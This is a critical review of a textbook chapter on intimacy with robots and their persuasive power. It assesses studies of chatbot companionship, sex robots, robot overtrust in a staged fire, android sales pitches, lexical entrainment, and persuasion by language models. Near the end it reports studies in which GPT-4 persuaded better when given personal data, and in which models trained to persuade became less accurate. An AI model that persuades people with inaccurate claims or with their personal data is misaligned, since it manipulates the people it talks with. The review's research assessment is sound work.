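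On this evidence, a few weeks with a chatbot do not make the average person noticeably lonelier. The risk seems greatest for people who use one heavily and have few friends, though the trials have not established that the chatbot causes their loneliness. The trials also didn't measure whether people find human conversation duller afterwards, which would have tested the flirt-line prediction directly. There is even less evidence on robots. The ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS has called for large, long-term studies of the relationships that users form with "their" social robots and of the effects on relationships between people (CNRS Ethics Committee, 2024).

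### The case against sex robots

Bartneck and his coauthors expect these problems to become more intense with sex robots. A partner who is always available and never tires might give users unrealistic or disrespectful expectations of people. They add, without citing a source, that such robots could harm the cognitive development of adolescents. Their fuller discussion, in section 9.5, opens with the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots.

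In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* (2016), Richardson starts from David Levy's prediction that people would love robots and have sex with them, for which he used prostitution as a model. She objects to this model because, she argues, only the buyer's wishes count in prostitution, and he treats the seller as a thing. In her view, a sex robot would reproduce that relationship with a machine in the seller's place and would encourage men to see women in the same way. Levy hoped that robots might replace prostitutes, but Richardson replies that earlier sexual technology had not reduced prostitution.

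Critics of the campaign answer that a sex robot does not differ morally from a sex doll or a vibrator. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that using the robot wrongs it, because none of these objects can suffer. It is a weaker reply to Richardson, who worries about how users will treat women, because a robot in the form of a woman represents a whole person and a vibrator doesn't.

Robert Sparrow develops the point about representation in *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017). He argues that it would be wrong to design a realistic female robot that can refuse sex so that its owner can act out a rape. Acting out the rape represents the rape of a woman, which expresses disrespect for women, shows a serious defect of character and may make real rape more common. Even if the designers had a better reason for letting the robot refuse, some users would probably ignore the refusal. A robot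 that can never refuse may also be objectionable, depending on what sex with it represents. It could represent sex with a woman who consents or with one whose consent doesn't matter.

Sparrow's claim that sex robots could increase rape depends on evidence about behaviour, but the rest of his argument would hold even if the robots never led anyone to commit a crime. The chapter also cites his warning that people might make robotic copies of former partners and abuse them. Such a copy involves a real person who never agreed to it, so comparing it to an ordinary doll no longer settles the ethical question.

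The chapter's one legal example is narrower than these arguments because it concerns the regulation of a kind of business, not private attachment. In 2018 a company planned to open a business in Houston where customers could try out sex dolls. The city council then widened its definition of an "adult arcade" to cover "anthropomorphic devices or objects" used for entertainment. This stopped customers from having sex with the devices on business premises, but people could still buy one and take it home.

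The chapter adds attachment to the dispute over sex robots. It describes the sex robots of the time as little more than silicone dolls, but says that a robot with sophisticated AI could have "some kind of relationship" with its user. This would create the risk of a one-sided bond, which the comparison with a vibrator leaves out. But the line between doll and robot is less sharp than this suggests, since some soldiers mourned bomb-disposal robots, which don't converse either. Conversation probably makes a bond more likely and stronger, because the machine can respond to affection in words.

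### Users, and the move to chatbots

*Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*, by Borenstein and Arkin, urged scientists to study intimacy with robots before the technology matured. Little of that research exists. *I, Sex Robot* (Cox-George and Bewley, 2018) looked for evidence on the health effects of sex robots and found no primary data, either for the harms critics predicted or the therapeutic benefits sellers advertised. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (Döring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 98 publications on sex robots and 29 on sex dolls. Most of the work on robots was theoretical, partly because so few people owned one.

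The best available evidence therefore comes from research on sex dolls. In *Exploring the Psychological Characteristics and Risk-related Cognitions of Individuals Who Own Sex Dolls*, Harper and colleagues (2023) compared 158 doll owners with 135 other people. The owners were more likely to regard women as unknowable and had lower sexual self-esteem, which partly fits Richardson's concern. But they reported less inclination to sexual aggression than the comparison group. The study relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it cannot show whether dolls change their owners or appeal to people who already think this way.

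Simulated romance with machines has become common without robot bodies. In *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults by Willoughby and colleagues, 19% of all respondents and 31% of young men said they had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. Trying such a chatbot is far from loving one, but the number of people who have used a sex robot must be tiny by comparison.

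Some users do describe love. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. Many members had not been looking for a partner and became attached while using a general-purpose chatbot for something else, much as soldiers became attached to bomb disposal robots. Members reported comfort and less loneliness, but also dependence. Some grieved when an update changed how their companion talked. The hypothetical partner in the chapter is always available, but the company that runs a chatbot can suddenly change or withdraw it.

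## Trust and persuasion: the authors' own experiments

To support its warning about manipulation, the chapter needs evidence that machines can change what people do, because people who love a chatbot do not necessarily do what it suggests. That evidence comes mainly from four studies that Wagner or Bartneck co-wrote. Two of them, on a fire evacuation and a sales pitch, tested people who had only just met the robot. These two studies can show that people obey or believe an unfamiliar machine, but not how much influence it gains once people see it as a friend.

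### A robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a rescue robot that had already made mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of the volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

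Once the door was closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had entered, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make a mistake. This is unlikely to be luck, because if a quarter of people would normally refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 would follow it only about one time in forty.

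The researchers then tried worse failures in several variants, with a total of 16 of the project's 42 volunteers. In one variant, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it in the fire. In another, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Some volunteers went there anyway, and most did not leave by the safe route they knew, though some of them may have stayed put rather than obeyed the robot.

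Wagner thought people obeyed the robot because they believe robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. The team also suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Showing the robot's uncertainty would correct a mistaken belief but might do little to reduce deference to authority. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. The team did not compare the robot with a human guide or an illuminated arrow, so the experiment cannot show how much of the obedience was due to the guide being a robot.

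The result surprised the researchers because their online experiments had led them to expect the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) gave 129 people 60 seconds to get out of a virtual building and "survive". About 70% chose to use a guide robot in the first round. In the second round, use fell by 50% after a robot that failed, compared with 3% after a robot that went straight to the exit. In another version, people stood to lose a one-dollar bonus, and 70% used the robot again after it had failed. Many said they were curious, and some thought a poor guide was better than none. Following a robot therefore does not always mean trusting it, and this may also apply to the staged fire.

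Robinette and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the staged fire or the online experiments better predict behaviour in a real fire. The staged fire was more frightening, but the online experiments had a larger and more varied group of participants. Wagner (2024) still concluded in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots.

### The character with 30 seconds to live

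The chapter cites the staged fire for a task in which a participant's "character in the environment" would perish unless it reached an exit within 30 seconds. It adds that people who had a good guide robot tended to name it and describe it in heroic terms. Participants in the staged fire had no characters, and the online experiments probably explain this discrepancy.

The experiment closest to the chapter's passage is *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), which was run online with 319 participants. Participants followed a robot to a meeting room in a virtual office, heard a fire alarm, and had 30 seconds to find an exit or they would "not survive". When the robot had taken a direct route to the meeting room, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% when it had taken a detour. Neither online paper reports that anyone named the robot or called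 it a hero. The chapter uses the passage as evidence of misplaced affection, but in this experiment most people did not follow the robot after it had made a single mistake.

The same experiment complicates the chapter's advice that robots should tell users how certain they are. An apology or promise immediately after the detour did not significantly raise the number of people who followed the robot, but the same messages did raise it when they appeared during the emergency. The message "This exit is closer" also raised it, although another marked exit was about equally near, and participants did not check. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, similarly found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when a simulated crowd was going another way. A robot's messages can therefore raise trust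 whether or not the robot is reliable. Reports of certainty will reduce overtrust only if designers make the robot report low certainty as readily as high certainty.

### An android advertises a headset

The chapter says that the first experiments with robotic sales representatives showed that robots "have sufficient persuasive power for the job". As evidence, it cites *Can An Android Persuade You* (Ogawa, Bartneck and colleagues, 2009), in which 32 students in Japan heard a pitch for an unbranded Bluetooth headset. Each student heard it from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in person, from a roughly life-size video of him, or from Geminoid HI-1, an android built as his copy. The students said how much they would pay for the headset before and after the pitch, and the researchers compared the change across the three groups.

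The researchers found no significant difference between the three versions (p = 0.774) and concluded that the android was as persuasive as the man. If all three were equally effective, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 77% of the time.

The experiment did not detect a difference between the android and Ishiguro, but the android could still have been considerably worse or better, because the sample was small. If the students were evenly divided, each group had about 11 people. Two groups that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large.

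Even if the three versions had the same effect, that effect may have been zero. The paper does not report whether the pitch raised the price that students offered, and no group went without a pitch. The closest evidence is that students who were more open to new experiences raised their offers more. The paper prints this correlation as 3.57, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so it was presumably 0.357. The students also named a price without having to pay it.

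The phrase "robotic sales representatives" overstates the android's role. It played a recording of Ishiguro's voice and reproduced movements captured from his body. The experiment tested whether a human sales pitch is less persuasive when an android delivers it, not whether a machine can work out what to say to a customer, which is the danger the chapter describes. Ogawa and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other robots, other cultures or people who are not students, but the chapter omits these warnings. It also mentions two studies of robots in shopping malls without reporting their findings.

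### Picking up a robot's words

Bartneck's later work concerns a less obvious kind of influence, which linguists call lexical entrainment: the tendency of people in conversation to adopt each other's words. For example, two people describing pictures to each other may both settle on "loafer" where either could have said "shoe". People do this with machines too, but perhaps only because they want the machine to understand them.

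One way to rule this out is to test people after the conversation has ended. In *Persistent Lexical Entrainment in HRI* (2017), which Bartneck wrote with Jürgen Brandstetter and others, people kept using a robot's words afterwards, although a human partner had a stronger effect. Bartneck told the NZ Herald that the researchers first established which word each participant would normally use, then consistently encouraged another. Brandstetter's thesis, *The Power of Robot Groups with a Focus on Persuasive and Linguistic Cues*, adds that no robot was in the room for the final test. It also reports that a robot could change people's attitude to an object by using a more positive or negative synonym for it.

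This is the best evidence of persuasion in the four studies, but the chapter cites the experiment only for the remark that people who spend time together start to talk alike, and doesn't mention the robot.

The chapter also mistakenly calls this mimicry the "Michelangelo phenomenon". Psychologists usually call unconscious mimicry the "chameleon effect". They use "Michelangelo phenomenon" for the way close partners help each other become the people they want to be, as Michelangelo was said to free a figure from the marble. A better example would be a robot that helped its owner break a bad habit, a use of persuasion that the chapter presents as benign.

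### From one robot to a whole population

In *Robots will dominate the use of our language*, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2017) used a computer simulation to study what would happen if millions of people owned robots, which an experiment with one robot cannot show. They modelled a real network of human contacts, gave robots to some of its members, and varied how many people owned a robot and how well connected the owners were. Words spread through the network as people and robots influenced each other, and the researchers observed what it took for one word to become fixed. When 11% of the people owned a robot, 95% of them ended up using the robots' words.

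In a town of 1,000 people, that means 110 people own a robot and 950 adopt the robots' word. Even if all 110 owners adopt it, the other 840 adopters must be among the 890 people who have no robot. Most of the spread must therefore happen outside the owners' homes, as people pick up the word from each other or from other people's robots.

Robots had less effect when their owners were well connected. A popular person talks to many others, so the robot's speech makes up a smaller share of what that person hears. Someone with few contacts hears the robot's word proportionally more often and then passes it on. According to the simulation, a company that wanted to spread a word would do better to give its robots to ordinary people than to celebrities.

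The scenario assumes that the robots all favour the same word and stick to it, while people adapt. That is plausible for devices that share a dictionary, but less so for devices from several competing manufacturers. The 11% threshold also depends on how easily the simulated people change their vocabulary. The simulation shows what would follow from these assumptions, which can be tested only by observing real people.

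The chapter rounds the figure to 10%, a difference of only ten owners in the town of 1,000. More seriously, it doesn't say that the figure came from a simulation. Students will read that Brandstetter and Bartneck "showed" that 10% ownership is enough to change a community's language, and may think that somebody observed such a community. In *My talk on Persuasive Robots at the Emotional Machines Conference*, Bartneck presented the figure as a forecast, writing that "it will only take 10% of us to own a robot". He was clearer when Rowe (2017) interviewed him for *‘Right now, we are all Truman’*, where he attributed the number to "our simulation" and calculated that New Zealand would need 400,000 robots.

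### The experiment the chapter leaves out

Bartneck had also co-written a paper on an experiment in which robots failed to influence people's language. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) adapted a famous test of peer pressure by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In Asch's test, several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and the researcher sees whether a real participant goes along with them.

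Each participant sat at the end of a row, next to either four human actors or four small humanoid robots. The robots wore different outfits and spoke with the actors' recorded voices. In one task everyone judged lines, and in the other they gave the past tense of English verbs. The actors or robots always chose the regular ending, even for verbs that do not allow it, so "run" became "runned". Other participants did the tasks alone for comparison.

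| Participants who answered | Regular ending, verbs with two accepted forms | Regular ending, verbs with only an irregular form |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39% | 6% |
| After four robots | 43% | 11% |
| After four humans | 59% | 27% |

People conformed to the human actors in both tasks. Those who answered after the robots did not differ significantly from those who answered alone. This is also a null result from a small group, with only 19 people, and the verb figures do not rule out a slight influence. But it is more informative than the null result about the headset, because people's conformity to the human actors showed that the method could detect conformity.

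Beckner and colleagues suggest that robots might "earn" the status of peers by chatting with participants first or behaving less predictably. The thesis similarly concludes that participants did not feel they belonged to the robots' group. This could explain why a robot that conversed with people did affect their words in the later experiment. It would also support the chapter's view that influence depends on a relationship, so it is odd that the chapter omits the earlier experiment, which would show readers that robots do not influence people merely by being present and talking.

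In a later study with 73 participants, *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), people were more receptive to a single robot than to a group, which also counts against robotic peer pressure. Bartneck told Rowe that his research had shown that people are receptive to group pressure "even executed by robots", but the experiment designed to test this had found no such effect.

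In the same interview he said that subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief to notice, had "proved highly successful" in the 1950s. Public alarm about the technique began in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary announced that hidden messages in a New Jersey cinema had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. Vicary later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim. This weakens both the interview statement and the chapter's own comparison with subliminal advertising. The episode is a better example of public alarm about an unproven technique than of secret mass persuasion.

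### Language models that persuade

Language models generate their own replies, so they allow a more direct test of the chapter's fear than an android with a recorded voice. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political leaning. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human.

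This fits the chapter's prediction that machines could use personal data to persuade people, and a company could gather far more than a few basic facts from a Facebook profile. A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the data matter less. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual had only a small effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

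The chapter's basic prediction, that a machine can persuade people in conversation, now has much better support than the headset experiment gave it. However, these models persuaded people differently from the way the authors describe. They had no face, micro-expressions or history with the participants, and relied largely on arguments and claims of fact. Neither study tested whether friendship would have made them more persuasive. Changing one's opinion on a political question is also quite different from doing something one "would rather not do", which is how the chapter defines the danger.

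Work on robots that use language models is at an earlier stage. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot experiment in which they varied a robot's appearance and the information it had about itself. They analysed the conversations qualitatively and were mainly testing whether their method was workable, so their results don't show how much a body adds to a language model's persuasiveness.

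The prediction about vocabulary also has some support. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed recordings of academic talks. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, so the change may not reflect their own vocabulary.

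People can also influence machines. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, people and language models played a game in which they had to develop a shared artificial vocabulary. The vocabularies that people and models developed together were more like those people developed with each other than those models developed with each other. The simulated robots never had to adapt in this way, which may be one reason they took over so easily.

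A rise in a few words that ChatGPT often uses is far smaller than the 95% adoption in the simulation, but it suggests that a widely used machine can change how people speak. It is weaker evidence for the chapter's concern about who controls this power. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose "delve" to influence anyone, and the word does not express an opinion the way "energy drink" might when a shopping assistant uses it instead of "fizzy drink".
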